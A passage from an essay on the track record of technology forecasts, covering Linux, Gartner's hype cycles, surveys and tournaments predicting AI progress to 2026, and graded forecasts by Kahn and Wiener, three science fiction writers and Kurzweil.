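Away from the desktop, Linux did better than almost anyone forecast in the 1990s. It runs most of the computers that deliver websites, and it has run all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers since 2017. Many of Microsoft's cloud customers use it. Android, which runs most smartphones, is built on Linux, and Google counted 3 billion active Android devices in 2021. Shuttleworth closed Ubuntu's first fault report in 2013, explaining that phones and tablets had ended Microsoft's dominance, although Ubuntu had done little to cause this.

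Linux can be classed as a hit or a false positive, depending on what was forecast. Every day, billions of people use the core that Torvalds wrote, but most people did not choose a free Linux desktop over Windows. An essayist could therefore truthfully list Linux among enthusiasts' successes or their failures. The only way to avoid this is to decide what the forecast was before looking at the result, and Linux users' most frequent forecast was about the desktop.

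The social forecast did no better on phones. Many Linux supporters wanted people to control the software they used, and to be able to read, change and share it. Most owners of Android phones don't know that their phones run Linux, and many can't replace it. Companies gained more of this freedom than individuals did. They share the cost of maintaining Linux, and their employees now write most of it. In 2019 IBM paid $34 billion for Red Hat, whose main product is a version of Linux for businesses. Linux fits Dixon's weaker claim, that hobbies lead to new industries, but not his claim that everyone would be doing what the hobbyists did.

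### Verdict

| | Built? | Adopted by most people? | Used as forecast? | Social effects as forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | Yes | No | For games and some training, but seldom for work or meetings | No |
| One Laptop per Child | Yes, at almost twice the price | No | Partly, but few children learned to program | No |
| Linux on the desktop | Yes | No | Yes, by a small minority | No |
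| Linux on servers and phones | Yes | Yes, mostly without knowing it | Few people forecast these uses | For companies more than for individuals |

Under the ten-year rule, Lanier's VR headsets should have reached mass use in about 2000, Linux in 2001 and Luckey's VR headsets in 2022. As of 2026, those dates are off by 26, 25 and 4 years, and the errors will keep growing unless the technologies reach mass use. Negroponte's laptops missed their target for about 2008 and will never reach it.

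### A wider count

Every year since 1995, Gartner, an American research and consulting firm, has published a chart that places emerging technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. Expectations rise quickly to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when the technology disappoints, and then climb slowly as people find practical uses for it. The curve roughly matches Amara's saying.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who had worked at Netscape, could not find a review of the old hype cycle charts, so he wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Despite the title, its count covers the seventeen charts from 2000 to 2016. Each chart records which technologies looked promising before anyone knew the outcome, so the charts are much less exposed to selection bias than a list of famous inventions.

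Mullany found more than 200 different technologies in Gartner's hype cycles. Over 50 appeared in one year and never again. Of those that Gartner tracked for several years, about a fifth became obsolete without ever succeeding in the mainstream. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve in even roughly the expected order. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle at all. He thought people believe it does because their memories are distorted.

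If a quarter of the technologies vanished after one chart and a fifth of the rest failed later, about 40% came to nothing. That figure could be too high, because Gartner also drops technologies from the chart when it renames them, merges them with others or considers them mature. The 2017 chart showed VR coming out of the trough, two to five years from mainstream adoption, and Gartner left it off the 2018 chart as too mature to be "emerging". The figure could also be too low, because many of the remaining 60% had not yet succeeded when Mullany stopped counting.

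The charts are also an imperfect sample of what enthusiasts backed. Gartner (2025) says it chooses a short "must-know" list from about 2,000 technologies and methods that it profiles each year. The full report costs $7,500, according to WHYY's *Believe the hype*, and most buyers are entrepreneurs and large companies. The charts may leave out ideas that fascinate hobbyists but have no obvious corporate use, and may keep business slogans that no programmer cares about for years. They can also add important technologies late. Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, points out that smartphones first appeared on the 2006 chart, already past the trough.

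## Artificial intelligence

The people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have predicted advances both far too early and far too late. In 1957 two of the field's founders forecast achievements within ten years that took nearly forty. In a 2023 survey of thousands of researchers, the forecast for the first computer solution of a great mathematical problem was about 2050, but it came in 2026. Enthusiasts for the other technologies mostly predicted advances too early.

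### Four forecasts for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first programs that searched for solutions by rules of thumb instead of following a fixed procedure. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave their joint lecture at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

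They had some evidence, listed in passages that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. One computer played a fair game of checkers, another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and one at the University of Illinois composed music. Their own program found proofs in logic. They warned that such examples were "still very few" but expected fast progress.

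IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline. Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* dates the theorem to 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture after running for eight days. The conjecture was that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. The logician Alfred Tarski had studied the problem without solving it. Beeson doesn't count the 1976 computer proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, because mathematicians had done the reasoning and left the computer 1,476 cases to check.

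In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton applied a stricter standard and concluded that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. Robbins had thought of his conjecture himself, and few people outside his field had heard of it. A judge who cares mainly about importance would say the forecast came true in 2026, 59 years late.

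The prediction about music came true sooner, and Beeson thinks computers met Simon's modest standard well before the 1990s. Most psychologists still don't write their theories as programs. When a professor asked Simon in 1998 for the source of the chess forecast, he replied that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). That is generous, since all four had dates and three either came true decades late or never did. Fortune (1958) made a safer prediction, that a computer might "someday" prove a brand-new theorem, but nobody could have planned around it without a date.

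### A study of 95 predictions, and its mistake

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined whether such forecasts are reliable. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala then compared experts' predictions with non-experts', and recent predictions with 15 that had already failed.

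Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. About a third of the expert predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 39% of those by non-experts. Forecasters had been saying for decades that it was about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 forecasters gave a date within five years of their own expected death.

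Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

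Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers trying to build general, human-like intelligence, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists and 27% among other AI researchers. The samples are small, but they suggest that the people most committed to the goal expected it soonest, while specialists with narrower aims were more cautious.

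Published predictions are also a biased sample of what researchers believe, because someone who expects little progress for fifty years seldom writes an article about it. In the 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most, correctly, did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The bold forecasts that people now quote as the field's opinion came from a few of its members.

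Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can estimate how long steady work will take but not when someone will have a new idea, and they didn't know which of these AI needed. Their example of a problem that needs a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to solve it.

### Researchers become too cautious

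Larger surveys avoid some of the bias because they ask everyone in a group the same question, but the sample in an early one was still lopsided. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that the typical respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reported that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents had attended a conference on building general intelligence, and that only 29 were leading experts. In Walsh's own, broader survey, the typical AI expert expected an even chance by 2061.

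Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 people, about one in five, responded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Both surveys asked when a task would become feasible, whether or not anyone chose to do it. The dates below are when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

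| Task | Survey | Even chance by | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2016 | 2024 | About on time |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | On a few routes |
| Write a bestselling book | 2016 | 2049 | Not yet |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | Not yet |
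| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026, 19 years early |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026, 24 years early |

The researchers did fairly well on translation and may do well on trucks too. They were furthest off on mathematics, where their forecast was too late by about as many years as Simon and Newell's had been too early. The two misses don't prove that the whole survey was badly calibrated, since an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success as early as 2026. But a school or government that planned around the middle of the forecast would have been unprepared.

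AI researchers had little warning that their forecasts were too cautious. In a late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076. That change could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that they sensed an acceleration. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and between that year's survey and the next, the forecast date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

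These long-range dates depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Researchers asked about the automation of all occupations gave a date of 2116, almost seventy years later than those asked about all tasks, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap.

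### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests but usually no special knowledge of the subject. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

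One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. The other three AI questions concerned standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

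The same tournament also asked about green technology, and there the experts' greater optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. A simpler explanation of both results than better foresight among technical people is that specialists expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, and AI happened to progress quickly.

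Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The four AI questions are closely related, so anyone who underestimated one probably underestimated them all. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030.

The best-known successful forecast is "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story published in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, an enthusiast who later worked at OpenAI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who often criticise AI forecasts, wrote in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate" but that his predictions about its social effects mostly got the direction of change wrong. Kokotajlo conceded the second point. He had expected, among other things, that AI-written propaganda and censorship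 would split the internet into separate political territories. People remember his essay because it did well, so it is weak evidence of how accurate other such essays were, but Kokotajlo, like Negroponte and Licklider, predicted the technology better than its social effects.

Commentators in the technology business made a different mistake. In *Acquired*, Willems reviewed ten years of the podcast of the same name and found that in 2016 people worried about AI replacing truck drivers and warehouse staff, but few worried about lawyers or programmers. The hosts and their guests thought of machine learning as a way to place adverts or detect fraud. They did not discuss the possibility of a single text box that hundreds of millions of people would use for all kinds of tasks.

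### Where things stood in late 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT was released. The internet reached its first billion users in about 2005, more than a decade after the web opened to the public. Chatbots had an easier start because their users already had phones and internet connections.

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids. On 6 October it released results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had fully solved 63% of them and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of those it tried, which is a remarkably high rate for problems that professionals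 had failed to solve. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per problem.

Mathematicians were as surprised as the surveys suggest. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes Tim Santens, who had considered one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's Claude models. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day. Beeson's prediction in the early 2000s that a five-hundred-page computer proof of a famous open question was "not imminent" held for more than twenty years.

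*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The practical value of these solutions is much less clear. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected people who understood the ideas to find some (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Other AI discoveries have already had an effect, including on holders of bitcoin in December.

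AI's effect on jobs is still unclear. Some studies find that young people are faring worse in the occupations most exposed to AI, while others find no clear effect. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) describes three views: that AI will greatly reduce employment, that it will change jobs gradually, and that it will create new ones. He adds that all three could happen at once, which is reasonable but means that almost any employment figure could be used to support one of the views.

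### Is it more like the internet or more like crypto?

People arguing about AI in public often cite one of two precedents. Supporters compare AI enthusiasts to the people who foresaw the rise of the internet in 1994. Critics compare them to cryptocurrency promoters and say the excitement is mostly salesmanship. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes how common this dismissive view has been on the political left. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a linguist's case against the idea of AI, Bender (2026) calls the name a marketing term, which John McCarthy and three colleagues chose partly to attract money for a summer project in 1956.

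#### Paid use

Customers pay AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI alone took in more than $10 billion in 2025. Unlike bitcoin, which most buyers hoped to sell for more, a chatbot subscription cannot be resold at a profit, so people who renew presumably got some use out of it or expect to.

On this test AI is much closer to the internet, including the internet in the years around the dot-com crash. Most users pay nothing, OpenAI has been spending more than it earns, and some chip suppliers have invested in the companies that buy their chips, much as makers of network equipment lent money to their customers before the crash. Many investors in AI could lose their money even if it turns out to be as useful as its supporters say.

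#### Measured performance

Outsiders can test what AI does. Lean can check whether a proof is valid regardless of who wrote it, and the Olympiad's problems were new to the AI systems that attempted them. Bitcoin has no comparable record of improvement at everyday payments, which its early enthusiasts expected it to be used for.

However, test scores can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a program that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

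Bender objects that the label "AI" covers unrelated things, such as chess programs, translation software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins, so a success in one makes the others look better than they are. This is a good warning about sepsis detectors and self-driving trucks, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis improves neither. It applies less well to the large language models behind chatbots, since the same model can now translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem.

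#### Financial stake

AI looks more like cryptocurrency in that some of the people making predictions about it have a financial interest in its success. The heads of AI companies make some of the boldest forecasts, and they need investors to believe them. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the mathematical results themselves. Andreessen's firm, which backed Bitcoin companies and web3, has also invested in AI.

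Unlike a bitcoin owner who recommends bitcoin, an ordinary user who recommends a chatbot gains nothing if a friend takes the advice. The researchers in the 2016 survey mostly worked at universities, and the superforecasters had no stake in AI, yet both groups underestimated how soon machines would do advanced mathematics. A listener who discounted the claims of everyone with something to sell would have made a worse forecast. A better rule is to give much more weight to claims that outsiders can check, such as a proof, than to those they can't, such as a promise to cure most diseases within a few years.

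So the internet is the better comparison for whether people will use AI. The comparison is less reassuring than the people who make it tend to assume, because internet enthusiasts were right about adoption but mostly wrong about how the internet would affect schools, governments and nationalism.

### How fast the effects will come

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects occur. If an AI designed a promising drug in an afternoon, the drug would still need clinical trials, which take years because testing on people is risky and heavily regulated. They want researchers to work out which parts of the testing could safely go faster.

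They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has improved very fast, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. If the gap persists, AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to its progress in other work, because mathematical answers are the easiest to check.

The main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and will then become so capable that today's estimates of its limits will be irrelevant. On this view, the slow spread of electric motors through factories is the wrong precedent because motors could not redesign the factories themselves.

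The historical record supports Kapoor and colleagues' case for slow change. Every technology covered so far took longer to change institutions than its enthusiasts expected, and some never did. But none of those technologies could do research, so the record doesn't rule out faster change from AI. The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In Kapoor et al. (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, members of both accept that AI's economic impact should at least rival the internet's. The research test may help decide between the two views. If agents start producing papers that reviewers accept, and AI progress then speeds up sharply, the case for slow change will be much weaker.

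### Verdict

Engineers have built machines that do what Simon and Newell forecast in chess and mathematics, but about thirty years late. Nobody has yet built a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person, which the researchers forecast for 2047. AI use has grown quickly to more than a billion people, but that is well short of most of humanity, so whether most people will use it remains an open question.

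People do use artificial intelligence to solve problems, as Simon and Newell expected, but even the technology business did not expect in 2016 that the most common use would be typing requests into a general-purpose chatbot. Kokotajlo's social forecasts for 2026 were mostly wrong. The large social forecasts, about employment and scientific progress, can't be judged until organisations have had time to change how they work.

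## Collections of technology forecasts that have been scored

Every case so far started from a technology, so someone had to choose which technologies to include. Several people have instead started from a forecaster and graded everything that person forecast in a book or over a career, so the failures count as much as the successes. This removes much of the selection bias, but not all of it, because someone still chooses the forecaster.

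Few of the forecasters below were technical enthusiasts in the sense used here. They include a nuclear strategist, three novelists and a physicist with a radio show. But they wrote about many of the same technologies, and their lists are long enough to score.

The resulting percentages are hard to interpret because they don't account for how bold the forecasts were. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several forecasters in 2022, includes Bryan Caplan, an economist who reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets. Caplan usually waits until someone predicts something drastic and then bets against it. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. He clearly has good judgement about which bets to take, but a reader would learn little from them about how the world would change. A score of 100% on safe forecasts may be worth less than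 30% on bold ones. Telling safe forecasts from bold ones requires a baseline, such as how likely well-informed people thought they were at the time, and hardly anyone has collected one.

Even when judges grade a complete list of forecasts, a generous judge and a strict one can interpret the same vague wording differently. The judges also know what happened, so a correct forecast may look more obvious to them than it was at the time.

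### One hundred forecasts for 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the most respected books in professional futurism. Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade all 100 soon after the deadline. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains how it worked. Eight experts from industry and universities independently gave each forecast a number from 1 to 5:

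1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", for one that was just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. This standard is fairly strict. If seven judges wrote "Okay" and the eighth wrote "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast did not count as accurate.

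About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their highest grades to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, television broadcast by satellite directly to homes, and the many uses of lasers. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and a cheap ground-based defence against missiles. They disagreed most about loosely worded forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which is so broad that it could hardly fail.

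Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion calling each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. The list is therefore a rare chance to check calibration, the match between how confident a forecaster was and how often the forecasts came true. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be wrong often, as long as they expected to be, but someone who is 90% sure of each of 100 things should see about 90 of them happen.

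The phrase "a great likelihood" is open to interpretation and need not mean 90% certainty. Muehlhauser found a clue a few pages later in the book, where Kahn and Wiener added 25 innovations that they considered "substantially less likely" and described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought the main 100 were all more likely than that, they must have put each of them above 83%. On this reading they were hugely overconfident, more so than untrained people usually are when they answer general knowledge questions. Even if "great likelihood" meant only 65%, they expected too many of the innovations to happen.

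#### Why computing came out ahead

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, ranging from aerospace and defence to health and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field. With 100 forecasts in total, the average field had only about eleven, so changing two verdicts in a field of that size would move its score by 18 points, which is not enough to explain the whole gap.

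Albright's explanation is that anyone could already see in 1967 that computing and communication equipment was becoming cheaper and more capable every year. Lower prices let more people experiment with the equipment, and some of them improved it, which kept the trends going. Hibernation and nuclear mining had no such trends. Albright advises forecasters to look for other technologies with the same pattern.

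Part of technical enthusiasts' good record may come from having picked a subject that is easy to predict. Their best-known successes, the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone, are all in computing, the one field where Kahn and Wiener also did well. Kahn and Wiener were generalists, yet they got 80% of their computing forecasts right from 33 years away.

A price trend is not enough to predict what people will buy. In the late 1990s, the futurist Patrick Dixon (not the Chris Dixon of the weekend rule) noticed that telephone lines were getting cheaper. According to Luu, he got the fall in price roughly right but concluded that homes would have a huge number of lines by 2005. Few people had a use for a fourth line, and mobile phones were spreading. Most people also didn't want a VR headset, even after headsets became much cheaper and better.

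### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky wanted to know whether people who think about the distant future are usually wrong. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser also worked. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics replied that past thinkers had been poor at this kind of forecast. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he needed forecasters who had written about technology but had not become famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

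He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the predictions. Its staff gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's published nonfiction, and spent eight weeks extracting the predictions and scoring them with help from contractors. They also offered readers $5 for each error found in the spreadsheet, a cheap and sensible precaution that few other graders have taken.

The table covers forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky excluded ambiguous cases and near misses from his percentages. The last column counts them all as wrong, which is harsher than most judges would be, so a fair figure probably lies between the two.

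| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without those | Share right if those are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each forecast, from generally known at the time to not suggested by any trend. The ratings are a substitute for the missing baseline, although the raters already knew which forecasts had come true. On the hardest forecasts, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17.

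Some of the successes are striking. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs and read passages from books. He also expected that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by then, with a manned expedition being planned. In the same year Clarke predicted that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on earth without knowing where they were. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, and Clarke thought fusion-powered factories might be extracting metals from seawater by 2000. Heinlein predicted both that medicine would conquer the common cold and that people would still be looking for a cure.

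Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". In a separate note, Leech recalled often smirking at a claim from the 1950s and then realising that it had come true under a different name. Hindsight can make old forecasts look sillier than they were, as well as more obvious, so a judge who works quickly could easily mark such a forecast wrong.

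Karnofsky concluded that the record was fine. He noticed that people who graded interesting long-range forecasts, including Kahn and Wiener's, repeatedly found accuracy rates of 40 to 50%. He thought Kahn and Wiener's real fault was overconfidence, which a forecaster can correct by stating honest probabilities. He also mentioned two other studies that found overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but he had read only their abstracts. He thought those rates meant little without knowing how hard the forecasts were, and the same limitation applies to his 40 to 50%.

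### Luu's stricter grades

Luu also started from a list he had not chosen, Wikipedia's page of well-known futurists. He graded forecasts as written, so a statement with two parts was wrong if either part was wrong. He skipped any forecast that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove it false.

The scores were low. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to improve at an ever faster rate, scored 7%, and Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Michio Kaku, a physicist, scored 3% on the first part of *Visions* (1997); Luu did not finish the book. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for it and thought this would make his forecasts more reliable than other people's. He predicted, for example, that the microprocessor would be obsolete by 2020.

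For contrast, Luu looked for people who had done better. His main example is Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and in 2004 published a list of predictions about the software industry. Luu scored the list 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, and thought Yegge would get 7 or 8 under the lenient rules that futurists apply to themselves. Yegge thought readers had been too generous to him. Luu also admired memos that Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft wrote in the 1990s, but he didn't score them because their predictions had no dates.

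Luu thinks the difference comes from how well people knew their subject and whether they studied their own mistakes. Yegge and Gates understood software in detail. The futurists applied a few big ideas, such as exponential growth or the importance of quantum physics, to subjects they knew only superficially. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year every year. The actual American gain was about 0.2 years per year, and it was not increasing.

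If Luu is right, technical enthusiasts have an advantage, because they usually know a great deal about the technology they back. But his evidence from Yegge and the Microsoft executives is weaker than his comparison between the futurists. Luu admits that he chose them from memory because they had done well, which again introduces selection bias, though he argues that Yegge kept making accurate forecasts after he first noticed him. Yegge also made only nine predictions, mostly about his own industry five to ten years ahead. Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor at Microsoft, knew the industry well and still said there was no chance that the iPhone would gain significant market share.

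#### What Luu disputes in Arb's scores

Arb's totals look much better than Luu's, and Luu gives several reasons. He would count a near miss as a miss, whereas Karnofsky left near misses out. He also objects to some of the items that Arb marked "unambiguously right". One can't come true because it is a series of questions, about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to enjoy. Another says that the effects of pollution would become more apparent, which only continues a trend that everyone had noticed. Others say only that something "may well" happen.

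These are fair objections to individual items, and they make the percentages less precise than two decimal places suggest, but they don't reverse the result. Luu accepts that even with stricter rules Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would score significantly higher than the futurists on his own list. This may be because the novelists sold stories for a living and had less need to impress anyone with their predictions than professional futurists, who have to say something surprising.

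### Why Kurzweil scores both 86% and 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded the 2009 forecasts from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). He marked 115 of the 147 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", because he expected them to come true within a year or two. Together these made up 86% of the forecasts. He marked three wrong.

Other people have also graded Kurzweil's predictions, and they disagree on how many the book contains. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces Kurzweil's own earlier count of 108. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 separate predictions and asked volunteers to grade them.

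| Grader | Forecasts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| A second group of volunteers | the same | 30% |
| Luu | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

Part of the gap between 86% and 7% is because the two men graded different lists. Luu used a list on Wikipedia that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited in support of the 86%. It includes forecasts for 2019, which Kurzweil could not have graded in 2010 and on which he did much worse. When Armstrong repeated his exercise for 2019, 52% of the volunteers' grades were a flat "false".

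But the lists overlap, and Kurzweil and Luu reached opposite verdicts on some of the same forecasts. One begins "Cables are disappearing" and describes keyboards, printers and other components communicating by short-range wireless. Kurzweil marked it correct, pointing to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi and noting that he had never said cables would fully disappear by 2009. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

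The wording of the forecast allows Kurzweil's reading, under which cables are disappearing if even a few people use wireless keyboards. But that reading makes the forecast very hard to get wrong, and readers in 1999 presumably took it as a claim about their own desks. He took the same approach to his forecast that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, for which his evidence included a jacket with many pockets for gadgets.

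Luu's strict scoring can also hide good predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Neural networks were in wide use by then and were about to become the most important technology of the following decade. Luu still marked the whole forecast wrong, because it said "and" and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection, were not widely used. The rule is consistent, but it means that the book's 7% score includes no credit for its best prediction.

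The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. A forecaster can therefore raise a score without any skill by attaching a safe prediction to every bold one. Related forecasts also distort the total. Ten forecasts that depend on faster chips may all succeed or fail together, so they are closer to one forecast than to ten.

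The volunteers had no reputation at stake and could give partial credit, so their 30 to 42% is probably the fairest summary of the forecasts for 2009. It is still a rough figure, because many of them skipped forecasts, and Luu calculates that there were only about three grades per prediction. He is harsher about the forecasts for 2019. When he averaged the grades for each of the 105 forecasts, only three rounded to "true". However, only 32 rounded to "false", and the remaining two-thirds were in between.

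Other people's scores for Kurzweil's predictions are all far below the one he gave himself. There was a similar gap on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, when a futurist gave himself 5 out of 10. Luu reports that most readers who graded the same list gave him 0, and the generous ones gave him 1.

### What Karnofsky and Luu infer about AI

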